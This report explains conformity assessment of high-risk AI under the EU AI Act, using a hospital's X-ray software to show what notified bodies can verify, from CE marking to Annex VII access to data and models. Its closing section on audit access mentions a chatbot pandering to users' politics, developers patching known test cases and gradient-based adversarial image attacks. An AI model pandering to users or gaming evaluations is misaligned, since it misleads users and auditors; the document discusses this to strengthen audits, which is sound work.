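# Conformity assessment of AI systems before they reach the market: what notified bodies can verify

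## What a conformity assessment is and who carries it out

A conformity assessment is a procedure for demonstrating whether a product meets its legal requirements. European Union law requires one before toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods can be sold. The AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), also requires one for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those in the classes subject to its detailed rules. The company behind a system often carries out the assessment itself, but in other cases it must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under a given EU law.

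Suppose a hospital is about to buy software that flags chest X-rays with signs of a collapsed lung and moves them to the top of the radiologist's list. The software's start screen shows the letters CE next to a four-digit number. The hospital's buyer wants to know what can be concluded about the software from this marking.

According to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance for businesses, the manufacturer affixes the mark and thereby declares that the product met EU rules when it went on the market. No central EU body issues the mark, and it does not show that a public authority has approved the software. If someone alters the product afterwards, the declaration may no longer hold. The four digits are more useful to the buyer because they identify a notified body, which the hospital can look up in NANDO, the European Commission's public database, to see which assessments it may perform.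 Without them, the hospital would have only the manufacturer's declaration. Danish Standards, Denmark's standards organisation, points out that a CE mark does not always mean that anyone tested the product.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) found that the system is "not watertight", that the mark is not a quality label, and that about 800 products a year have to be taken off the European market because they are neither safe nor healthy. That figure covers goods in general, including bicycle helmets, and comes without the total number of CE-marked products on sale, so it does not give a failure rate. It does show that a product can carry the mark and still be dangerous.

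### What counts as a conformity assessment

The AI Act defines conformity assessment narrowly, as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 3*). These requirements cover areas such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. EU product law in general uses a wider definition, under which the object assessed may also be a process, a service, a person or an organisation. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at the German Accreditation Body (2026), starts from this wider definition. Under either definition, the assessor compares an object with a list of requirements and has no duty to look at anything outside that list, even if it matters to a hospital.

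Market surveillance is one of several activities that resemble conformity assessment. Public authorities use it to control products already on sale, and they can demand the supplier's documentation, stop further sales or order a recall. They may visit the X-ray supplier two years after the hospital's purchase, following an accident, or they may never visit at all.

A supplier can also pay a consultancy for a voluntary audit, for example to check whether the software works equally well for men and women. The supplier cannot use even a careful audit of this kind to justify a CE mark. The European Union also warns in its guidance that some organisations issue voluntary certificates without testing the product.

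Certifying a management system differs from assessing a product, though the two are easily confused. The certifier examines a company's procedures, such as who approves a new release, how staff record complaints and what happens when a test fails. A company with exemplary procedures can still make a mediocre product. Certifiers therefore work to different standards, EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems and EN ISO/IEC 17065 for products, processes and services. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers the product standard for notified bodies that follow the AI Act's own procedure, because these bodies must assess the technical documentation (the file on a system's design, data, tests and risks) as well as audit the provider's quality management system. The two kinds of assessment therefore overlap under the AI Act, where a good part of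 a notified body's work is auditing procedures.

Research evaluation is the least constrained of these activities. A university group might run five lung-detection models on the same archive of X-ray films and publish a ranking. The researchers choose the question and the test, and the result is not a legal pass or fail. They often test a model without the screens, alarm thresholds and instructions that come with a product. A hospital may well learn more from such a ranking than from a certificate, but it cannot treat the ranking as proof that a product is legal.

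### First, second and third parties

Assessors also differ in their relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the supplier checks its own software. The AI Act calls this internal control. In a second-party assessment, the customer checks it. For example, a hospital might run the software on five hundred of its own past scans before signing the contract. A third-party assessor, such as a notified body, is independent of both supplier and customer.

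The AI Act provides for internal control or assessment by a notified body, depending on the type of system, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Act has no procedure for the customer's trial, which is a little odd from the hospital's point of view, since its own trial is probably the only one of the three assessments that involves its own patients.

The manufacturer remains fully responsible for the product even when a notified body examines its case for conformity. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), the template for modern EU product laws, states that the manufacturer knows the design and production in detail and is best placed to carry out the whole procedure, so conformity assessment "should therefore remain the obligation of the manufacturer alone".

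### Who does what

Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the example, the provider is the software company, and the hospital, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer. The provider states the intended purpose, which is the use the system is meant for, including its context and conditions. It then writes the technical documentation, runs the tests and, if the law requires it, applies to a notified body. After the sale, it must collect and review experience from the system's use (post-market monitoring). It also needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

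Notified bodies are mostly private organisations, and the national accreditation body usually establishes that they are competent. Each country has one such body, a non-profit public authority that assesses laboratories, inspectors and certifiers against the relevant standards and monitors them afterwards. Accreditation is the preferred evidence of competence but is not compulsory. Under the European Parliament and Council's 2008 decision, a state may do the evaluation itself, provided that it sends the required documentary evidence to the Commission and the other member states.

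The notifying authority makes the actual decision. This national authority assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies. It gets its name from the last step, in which it notifies the Commission and the other member states, through NANDO, that a body fulfils the requirements, as the European Union Agency for Railways' *Notification* entry explains. The other states may object before the new body starts work. This matters to them because a notified body may offer its services throughout the Union, so a lax designation in one country would let weak products into all of them.

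A notified body is designated only for particular kinds of system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, lists the codes used to specify them. One set of codes refers to the product law concerned, another to biometric systems, and a third to the underlying technology. To assess the X-ray software, a body would presumably need both the code for medical devices and the code for machine learning on images and video.

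The market surveillance authority takes over after the sale. Before the sale, it acts as the notified body in one case, when police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has supervised certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model). If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it, and the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body that acts on its behalf.

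### Laws, standards and the mark

EU legislators try to limit product laws to essential requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leave the technical detail to European standards organisations. A standard becomes harmonised in the full legal sense when the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it then gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Providers may choose another way to comply, since harmonised standards are voluntary even though the CE mark is mandatory, according to FPS Economy, the Belgian economy ministry.

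The drawback of that freedom is that a provider without a standard must argue from the wording of the law, and its assessor must judge the argument from the same wording. The 2008 decision calls for essential requirements precise enough for an assessor to apply even where no standard exists, a condition that is hard to meet with a word like "appropriate". This matters a good deal for AI because most of the standards are still unfinished.

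At the end of the assessment, the provider affixes the CE mark. If it supplies the system digitally, it can use a digital mark, as long as users can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. Where several EU laws require the CE mark, a single mark covers all of them, according to the European Commission's *Article 48* page. On medical software that falls under the AI Act, for example, the mark will indicate conformity with both the medical devices law and the AI Act.

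This arrangement is about forty years old. The European Commission (2007) traced it to a Council resolution of 7 May 1985 on a "new approach" to technical harmonisation. According to the summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, the resolution restricted the law to essentials and moved technical detail into standards. A Council decision of 1993 set the basic rules for the CE mark and for a set of standard assessment procedures. In 2008 EU legislators replaced it with Decision 768/2008/EC, which sets out a range of these procedures, called modules, from the least to the most stringent, so that they can choose the ones that suit the risks each product law covers. They also tightened the criteria for notified bodies, having concluded that the existing ones did not ensure a uniformly high level of performance. The AI Act's own notified-body procedure largely copies one of these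 modules, H1. The medical devices law has its own procedures.

### When the rules apply

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law. The European Parliament and the Council said they postponed the requirements because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

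Our hospital's software belongs to the second group. If the hospital buys it in December 2026, the CE mark declares conformity with the medical devices law but not with the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The same might be true of a purchase in 2029, because a provider that has lawfully placed one unit on the market before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model without an AI Act assessment as long as the design stays the same. Software makers revise their products often, so the exemption may not last long. For systems intended for public authorities, it ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

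### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that it does what its users need. A system can pass one check and fail the other, as simple arithmetic shows for the X-ray software.

Suppose the specification requires the software to flag at least 90% of chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung and at most 10% of the rest. The provider tests it on a well-chosen set of X-rays, it scores exactly 90% and 10%, and the notified body confirms the result. A hospital then runs it on 1,000 routine X-rays, of which 20 show a collapsed lung. The software flags 18 of the 20 and 98 of the other 980, so only 18 of its 116 alarms, fewer than one in six, are right. On a trauma ward where 200 X-rays in 1,000 show the condition, the same software with the same verified figures would raise 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones,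 so more than two in three would be right. Radiologists on the trauma ward might come to rely on the alarms, while their colleagues reading routine X-rays might learn to dismiss them. No test of the software alone can show whether any patient gets treated sooner.

The AI Act does address validation. In the definitions that the European Commission reproduces, a system's performance is its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and testing data serve to confirm the expected performance before the system goes on the market. (The Act uses "validation data" for something else, the data that developers use to evaluate and tune a model during development.) But the provider specifies the intended purpose, in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider that says its system flags signs of a collapsed lung on frontal chest X-rays of adults can support that claim with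 a set of labelled X-rays. To claim that the system shortens the time to treatment, it would have to study working hospitals, and it has little commercial reason to do that voluntarily.

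## Which AI systems need a notified body

Article 43 of the AI Act mainly determines whether anyone outside the company checks a provider's claims before the sale. The answer depends on where the system falls in Annex I, which lists product laws, and Annex III, which lists uses. It does not depend directly on the size of the risk or the complexity of the software.

According to the European Commission, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in Annex I, and that product must undergo third-party assessment. A system is normally also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Jacobs and colleagues describe an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished.

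### The procedure in four questions

The provider of a high-risk system can find the right procedure by answering these questions in order:

1. Does a product law in Section A of Annex I cover the system? Then the provider follows the procedure in that law, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements.
2. Does the product law appear in Section B instead, as the laws on cars, aircraft and (since July 2026) machinery do? Then Article 43 does not apply, and the product's own law governs any assessment.
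3. Is it one of the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III? Then a notified body must assess it, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt where standards are missing. A provider that has applied them may choose between a notified body and internal control.
4. Does the use appear anywhere else in Annex III? Then the provider carries out the assessment itself, whether or not it has followed a standard.

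A biometric provider that applies only part of a standard does not qualify for internal control. Under Article 43, if the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part. Because the standards are still unfinished, a biometric provider preparing for December 2027 has to plan for a notified body.

Such a provider can normally choose any notified body designated for its kind of system. For police, immigration and asylum systems, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead. Under Article 74(8) of the Act, this is the national data protection authority or another authority with similar guarantees of independence. For systems that EU institutions will use, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which the European Commission identifies as their market surveillance authority.

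A public authority, rather than a company paid by the provider, therefore examines the file of a police system. But the same authority supervises the system afterwards and may have to find fault with its own approval. The rule also applies only within the notified-body procedure. Once complete standards exist, the provider of a police face recognition system can apply them, choose internal control and avoid any outside examination before the system goes into use.

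### Five cases

An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photo does not count as high-risk biometrics, because the text of Annex III in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who she claims to be. A system that compares the faces in a crowd with a database performs remote biometric identification, so it falls under point 1. Software that searches audiovisual archives for selected public figures, an example on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, also falls under point 1. Until the standards are ready, the providers of both these systems need a notified body.

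A hiring tool that ranks applicants falls under the employment heading of Annex III, so its provider uses internal control. The provider cannot choose the Act's notified-body procedure, although it could pay for a voluntary audit. A tool that decides which of ten thousand applicants get an interview therefore needs no outside assessment, unlike the archive software, which finds old footage of a minister.

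The hospital's X-ray software is itself a medical device, so its provider follows the medical devices law, which is listed in Section A. That law classifies devices by risk. Ordinary class I devices don't need a notified body, but class IIa, IIb and III devices do. Diagnostic software is normally in class IIa or higher, and it is in class III if a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. A collapsed lung can be fatal, so the provider will need a notified body, which assesses the software against the medical devices law and the AI Act together.

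The fourth case is a factory press with a camera and a trained model that stop it when a hand comes too close. Until July 2026, Article 43 covered this safety function. Its conformity assessment now falls only under the Machinery Regulation, the EU's product law for machines, which may still require a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the regulation requires third-party assessment for safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether a model that the manufacturer freezes before delivery fits that description.

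Finally, suppose a firm writes software, on a doctor's prescription, to calculate drug doses for one patient with a rare disease. A mistake could kill the patient, so by risk the software belongs in class III. But it is a custom-made device, and the medical devices law requires a notified body for custom-made devices only if they are class III implants. Since no third party has to assess the software, it does not meet the AI Act's definition of a high-risk product. The firm therefore does not have to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on data, risk management and human oversight.

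Jacobs and colleagues call this a highly problematic gap that legislators probably did not intend and should close urgently. They acknowledge that the medical devices law protects patients of custom-made devices in other ways. They do not say how many such devices contain AI, but the number may well be small, since adapting a mass-produced device to a user does not make it custom-made under the law. Software sold to fifty clinics and adjusted for each patient, for example, would probably not count as custom-made.

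### What the product laws leave out

For AI in products, the thoroughness of the check depends on laws that mostly predate the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues went through the laws that Section A listed before the amendment and recorded which assessment procedures each allows for which products. They found that every module in the 2008 decision is available for at least some products.

The modules differ in what the assessor examines. In module B, a notified body examines the design, usually with a specimen of the product. Module C follows B and makes the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that production matches the approved type. In module F, a notified body verifies the finished products against the type, and in module G it verifies a single unit. In modules D and H, it audits the manufacturer's quality system, which covers only production in D but also design in H. The table gives four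 examples from the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues.

| Product | Procedures to choose from | Choices without a quality-system audit |
|---|---|---|
| Toys not built to harmonised standards | B with C | B with C |
| Machinery that always needs a third party | B with C; G; H | B with C; G |
| Radio equipment not fully built to harmonised standards | B with C; H | B with C |
| Equipment for explosive atmospheres, strictest category | B with D; B with F; G | B with F; G |

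Annex VII, the AI Act's own notified-body procedure, checks both the organisation and the system. Few of the product laws offer anything similar. Under the original AI Act, a manufacturer could put AI into a safety component and choose modules B and C without any outside review of how it developed, released and monitored its software.

Jacobs and colleagues consider this a serious omission because AI systems may change through learning or behave in ways that cannot be fully predicted from a single examination. The company's response to a drop in performance then matters as much as the test result. Their argument is strongest for systems that keep learning in use. It also applies, less strongly, to frozen models, because a hospital may buy a new scanner or begin to treat different patients, and the software's error rate may rise even though its code has not changed.

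The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment would have added the missing audit, but it would also have deleted the sentence that applied Annex VII's rules on examining the system to products. Jacobs and colleagues warned that a manufacturer using module H could then have passed with an audit of its organisation alone, without anyone having to test or inspect the AI system.

Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, a week before the Official Journal published the final amendment, which does not have this flaw. In the new Article 43(3), the European Parliament and Council require an assessment of the quality management system and apply points 3, 4.3, 4.4, 4.5 and 5 of Annex VII and one paragraph of point 4.6. In the European Commission's *Annex VII*, points 3 and 5 cover the audit of the quality system and its later surveillance. Points 4.3 to 4.5 cover the examination of the technical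 documentation, including access to data, further tests and, as a last resort, access to the model. If a system's training data fall short, the paragraph from point 4.6 requires the provider to retrain the system before applying again.

Point 4.7, under which the notified body assesses changes to a certified system, does not apply to AI in products. For those systems, the product law determines whether the notified body assesses changes.

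Several of the criticisms still apply. The AI Act still relies on product laws, most of which were written without AI in mind, to decide which products are risky enough to count as high-risk. If a product never needed a notified body, adding AI that makes it more dangerous will not bring it into the high-risk class unless the product law provides for that. The gap for custom-made devices also remains, because Parliament and Council kept the condition that creates it. Follow-up also still differs for most Annex III systems, whose providers check their own quality management system once and face no surveillance audits by a notified body.

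### What else changed in 2026

The transfer of machinery to Section B is the largest change of scope. The European Parliament and Council justified it on the grounds that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlap and that the rules needed simplifying. The Commission must write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those made for the AI Act.

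It is less clear who will check a machine builder's quality management system. The Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, but its new power covers only the Machinery Regulation's list of health and safety requirements, not the assessment modules. The new Article 43(3) does not apply to machines. Unless the Commission finds another way to provide for an audit, the builder of the press could still choose modules B and C, and the weakness that Jacobs and colleagues found would remain for machinery.

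In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B too, as part of its revision of the medical device rules. The July 2026 amendment leaves them in Section A, so for now the supplier of the X-ray software must plan for a combined assessment. If Parliament and Council adopt the proposal, Article 43 will no longer apply to the software, and the notified body's work on the AI will depend on what the medical devices law then requires.

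Parliament and Council also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or other ends unrelated to safety does not count. Orrick, a law firm, calls the test narrower in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but the legislators kept an important part of the old test, so a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger people.

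In a lift, software that sends cars to the busiest floors is not a safety component, but software that checks whether the doorway is clear is one. Software meant only to optimise the motor's speed is also a safety component if a fault could make the lift run dangerously fast. A provider therefore cannot escape the rules just by describing its product as a convenience. What a product law calls a safety component does not settle the question either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat the AI Act's definition as independent of those in other laws, although the draft dates from before the amendment.

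AI in a product also no longer becomes high-risk through Annex I if the product needs third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. This probably excludes much radio equipment, since the mapping shows that manufacturers can always assess its health and safety aspects themselves.

The amendment also settles whether AI in a product is high-risk when the manufacturer can skip the notified body by applying harmonised standards, as some product laws allow. On a strict reading of the AI Act, it would not be, because the manufacturer isn't obliged to involve a third party. Jacobs and colleagues argued against this reading because Article 43 already set conditions for using the exemption with high-risk AI, and those conditions would be pointless if using it took the system out of the high-risk class.

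The new wording fits their view. A toy with an AI safety component can be high-risk, and its manufacturer can still assess it without a notified body if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards for the toy and harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Parliament and Council state expressly that the manufacturer keeps its choice of procedure even when the system is high-risk. They do not explain who should then assess the quality management system. The points of Annex VII that they cite are all written for assessment by a notified body.

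Some systems fall under both annexes, such as medical software that reads emotions from a patient's face to help diagnose depression. Since the amendment, their providers follow the product law. That makes little difference for most diagnostic software, which needs a notified body anyway, but it might for a wireless camera that recognises faces. If the radio equipment law "covers" the camera's AI, the manufacturer could use that law's procedures, which often allow self-assessment. The amendment does not define how closely the AI must be connected to a product law to count as covered.

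By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where a law in Section A already protects people at least as well as the AI Act. Providers of the systems concerned may then be exempt from some of the Act's requirements, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. This could reduce what a notified body checks without changing which systems need one.

The AI Office's new role appears at first to affect few assessments. The office supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and AI that companies build on their own general-purpose models, except systems related to products in Annex I. Among these systems, third-party assessment is compulsory mainly for biometrics. A company that used its own general-purpose model to build emotion recognition software, for instance, would apply to the Commission, which must entrust the assessment to a notified body. The provider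 pays that body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly. Presumably the Commission also selects the body, so the provider would lose its usual freedom to choose one.

### The argument over self-assessment

For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment and education, only the provider assesses the system before it is sold. The legislators explained why in a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act (European Commission, *Recital 125*). They considered a third-party procedure important because high-risk systems are complex and risky. But they argued that professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, and that AI outside products poses different kinds of risk. They therefore limited third-party assessment to products and biometrics, "at least in an initial phase".

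The conclusion also assumes, though the legislators did not say so, that an outside check by someone without the right experience is worth less than the money and time it takes. That could be true. A certifier who knows electrical safety but has never studied discrimination might approve a biased hiring tool, and employers might trust the tool more because of the certificate. The provider would also have paid the fee and lost several months.

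Critics such as the technology law scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), pointed out that under the draft, providers would assess most high-risk systems themselves. A company about to launch a product has an interest in finding that it complies, even if certifiers are inexperienced.

The argument that providers can assess their own systems, because they know them best and risk a fine for a false declaration, is stronger for a press than for a hiring tool. If a press crushes a hand, people notice and an inspector can investigate. An applicant whom software has ranked 400th receives a rejection, can't compare her treatment with anyone else's, and may not know that software was involved. If supervision after the sale depends on complaints, it will be weakest for the uses that nobody outside the company checks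 beforehand.

The premise about experience is also partly circular, because certifiers learn by certifying. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other uses in Annex III, but it must take into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Few companies will build capacity for assessments that nobody has to buy. The best reply is that work on biometrics and medical devices will teach assessors skills they can use elsewhere, such as checking a dataset or a test's design. That seems right for statistical skills, but an assessor of X-ray software will not learn much about employment discrimination.

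The exception for biometrics is harder to reconcile with the recital, because certifiers were not obviously more experienced with emotion recognition than with CV ranking. A tester can at least count a face recognition system's errors, because it identifies either the right person or the wrong one. Emotion recognition also falls under the stricter rule, even though testers have no equally firm set of correct answers to check it against.

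Other objections weigh against relying on notified bodies. Jacobs and colleagues cite legal scholars who question whether technical requirements can capture fundamental rights at all, including Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, whose *The European Union's AI Act* (2024) criticizes the Act's approach. If they cannot, a notified body would add little, since it would judge a hiring tool against the same inadequate requirements as the provider. Jacobs and colleagues also note that scholars object to leaving assessments to private bodies under contract with the providers they assess.

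Someone persuaded by these objections has little reason to want more notified bodies, and might prefer that public authorities do the assessments, as they already do for police biometrics. That would require many civil servants who understand both machine learning and the law of the relevant field, and member states have been slow to set up even the authorities they already need.

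## What evidence a notified body receives and what it can check

Almost everything a notified body learns about an AI system comes from the provider seeking the certificate. The provider writes the technical file, chooses the test data, runs the tests and reports the results. The notified body can question this material, ask for more and, in some cases, test the system itself. Annex VII of the AI Act sets out the procedure. Biometric providers that use a notified body follow the whole annex, while the provider of the X-ray software follows parts of it alongside the medical devices law.

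### From application to surveillance

Under Annex VII, as reproduced by the European Commission, a biometric provider makes two applications. The application for its quality management system lists every AI system covered, includes the technical documentation for each, and explains how the provider keeps its procedures effective. The other application is for a single AI system and contains that system's documentation. In both, the provider must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from seeking two assessments and using the more favourable one.

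The notified body then compares the quality management system with Article 17 of the Act. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces the article's thirteen items in a guide for companies. The items include procedures for verifying the design, for testing before, during and after development, and for handling data from collection and labelling to storage. The provider also needs procedures for managing risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping records, and it must define managers' responsibilities. It may adapt these measures to the size of its organisation, as long as this does not reduce the level of protection.

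An audit of procedures can produce evidence about the product too. Suppose the X-ray company bars anyone who trains the model from opening the folder of test images. The auditor can read the rule, ask for the folder's access log and talk to the engineers. If the log shows that the training team opened the folder eleven times, the auditor has learned something the company was unlikely to put in a report.

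After examining the documentation, the notified body must give reasons for its decision. If the system conforms, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which names the provider, identifies the system and states the conclusions and any conditions for validity. If the system does not conform, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail.

The notified body then keeps the provider under surveillance. The provider must report intended changes to its quality system and admit auditors to the premises where it designs, develops and tests its AI. Annex VII requires "periodic" audits but sets no interval. During these audits, the notified body may also retest any system that holds a Union certificate.

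It is unclear from the wording whether this last power extends to the X-ray software. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council applied the surveillance rules to AI in products, but not the paragraph that creates the Union certificate. The X-ray software will have a certificate under the medical devices law instead. It would be sensible to treat the two certificates as equivalent here.

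### What the file contains

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists nine parts that the technical documentation must have, as far as they apply to the system. The longest covers development, including the provider's design choices and assumptions, what it built the system to optimise, which pre-trained components it used, where the training data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them. The provider must also describe the human oversight measures, the cybersecurity measures, any changes planned in advance and the tests.

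The other, shorter parts include a general description of the system with its intended purpose and version, an account of its limits and its accuracy for particular groups of people, and an argument that the chosen performance measures are appropriate. The provider also describes its risk management system, lists the changes made to the AI system and the standards it applied (or the solutions it used in their place), and includes the declaration of conformity and a plan for monitoring the system after the sale.

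The file must describe the datasets but need not contain them, so an assessor who has only the file cannot examine the X-rays. The provider must also include its test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, so a file that contains only the best result is incomplete.

Since the amendment, small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. Many makers of medical AI are small, so assessors may often start with less documentation and have to get the rest by asking questions.

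### The order of access

A notified body starts with the documents. If necessary, it then gets full access to the training, validation and testing datasets. This access may be remote, so that data such as patients' images can stay on the provider's servers. The notified body can require the provider to supply further evidence or run further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. The last things it can access are the trained model and its parameters, which are the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its output.

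A notified body must meet much stricter conditions to see the model than to see the data. It can access datasets when access is relevant and necessary to its task, so an assessor could ask for them on the first day. Before it can access the model, it must have exhausted all other reasonable means, found them insufficient and given reasons for its request. Trade secrets law still protects the provider.

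The body's duty to test is also conditional. If the provider's file convinces the assessor, the body can certify a system without running it. This can be reasonable, since a provider with 5,000 well-documented test images has better evidence than an assessor could produce with 200. But the body then tests only if an assessor notices a problem in the file, which the provider has an incentive to make look sound.

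Source code does not appear in this sequence. Team-NB, the European association of medical notified bodies, says in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that its members may see source code if tests and audits are not enough. However, the paper cites Article 74, which deals with market surveillance authorities. Under Annex VII, a notified body could perhaps ask for code as "further evidence", and a provider that refused would risk not getting its certificate.

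The Commission proposed to drop notified bodies' access to datasets for AI in products, but the change was not adopted. BSI (2026), itself a notified body, objected that bias, gaps in the data and inappropriate use of data might go undetected. BSI sells these assessments, so it had an interest in keeping them thorough, but its objection was sound because some errors in a test result cannot be detected without seeing the data.

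### Which claims an assessor can check

How much access an assessor needs depends on the claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as evaluating evidence against a specified claim, within a given scope and by given criteria. Test results are one type of evidence in this scheme, along with logs, data, documentation and development records. The table groups some claims the X-ray company might make according to how an assessor could check them.

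| Way of checking | Example of a claim | What the assessor does | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting records | No patient in the test set appears in the training data | Compares the patient lists of both datasets | One patient may have two identification numbers |
| Recomputation | The software flagged 460 of 500 collapsed lungs | Recounts from the logged outputs and labels | The labels may be wrong |
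| Fresh test | The software works on X-rays from portable scanners | Runs it on such X-rays from a hospital unknown to the provider | The hospital may be untypical |
| Expert judgement | The remaining risk of missing a collapsed lung is acceptable | Weighs missed cases against the benefit of faster treatment | Another expert may disagree |
| Not possible before use | Radiologists will keep reading unflagged X-rays carefully | Reviews the instructions and the monitoring plan | Habits may change after a year of good results |

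A claim can move from one row of the table to another depending on what evidence the notified body has. If it has no X-rays from portable scanners, it must rely on the provider's records of the test it ran, and can then check only those records, not the system's performance on such X-rays. Expert judgement is also harder to avoid than the table suggests, because somebody has to decide how many records to inspect and which new test is worth running.

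### One claim followed through the checks

Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a collapsed lung that the software flags. The claim "sensitivity 92% on an independent test set" would be true, for example, if the test set contained 500 such X-rays and the software flagged 460 of them.

Recomputation is the easiest check. The assessor takes the test log, compares the software's output for each X-ray with the label, and recounts the results. This will catch arithmetic mistakes. If the log records the version and the alarm threshold, the assessor will also catch a result from last year's version or from a more sensitive setting than the one on sale. But the count can come to exactly 460 even if the claim is false.

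One possible reason is leakage, meaning that information from the test set reached the model during training. Suppose 200 of the 500 X-rays come from patients whose other X-rays were in the training data, and the software flagged 198 of those 200 but only 262 of the remaining 300. Its sensitivity on patients who weren't in the training data would then be about 87%.

To check whether the same patients appear in both the training and test data, the assessor needs the patient lists for both datasets. The file might indicate an overlap, for instance if it says that the company divided its data by image rather than by patient. If the company deleted the patients' identities to protect their privacy, the comparison is much harder, and the assessor has to search for suspiciously similar images or trust the company's account of how it divided the data.

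Finding wrong labels requires a different check. Suppose the company took its labels from the hospital's original reports, and the radiologists had overlooked 40 small collapsed lungs. Those X-rays would be labelled healthy in the test set. If the software flagged only 10 of them, it found 470 of 540 collapsed lungs, again about 87%. Recounting the log would reproduce the wrong figure, and checking the patient lists would not reveal the error.

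The file must describe the labelling procedure, so an assessor can at least see that only one radiologist read each image and that nobody checked the labels. To measure the labelling errors, other radiologists would have to reread a sample that includes X-rays labelled healthy, because the 40 missed collapsed lungs are not among the 500 X-rays labelled as collapsed lungs.

Selective reporting is even harder to detect. The company may have tested its software at four hospitals, obtained results of 92%, 88%, 87% and 85%, and filed only the 92%. Its log, patient lists and labels for that hospital could all be faultless. The company would have broken the rule on filing all test reports, but an assessor can't discover the missing reports by reading the one that was filed.

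The audit of the quality system is more useful than the technical file for finding tests that the company left out. The auditor can compare the test plan with the reports, look for hospital data that the company paid for and never mentioned, and ask the engineers why they abandoned a version. A company determined to hide a test can probably still do so, but only if everyone who worked on it stays silent.

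A test on X-rays the provider has never seen, with carefully checked labels, could expose the inflated figure in each of these cases but would not explain the cause. A result of 87% might point to leakage, or the new hospital's patients might be harder to diagnose. With only 100 collapsed lungs in the new set, chance could easily hide the difference between 87% and 92%. Even if the 92% is correct, the assessor must still judge whether it is enough, since the Act sets no minimum.

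### How far inside the model an assessor should look

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access that an outside auditor can have to an AI system. With black-box access, the auditor can only enter inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its parameters and intermediate calculations, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

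One argument against relying on black-box access is that a system has far too many possible inputs to try them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so they can find failures but can't rule out others. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

With white-box methods, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently. The auditor can use the model's gradients to calculate how to alter each pixel of an image to push the model towards a mistake, whereas a black-box tester has to try alterations one after another. An auditor can also examine what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If nobody can tell from the model's internal calculations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against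 pandering than many harmless conversations.

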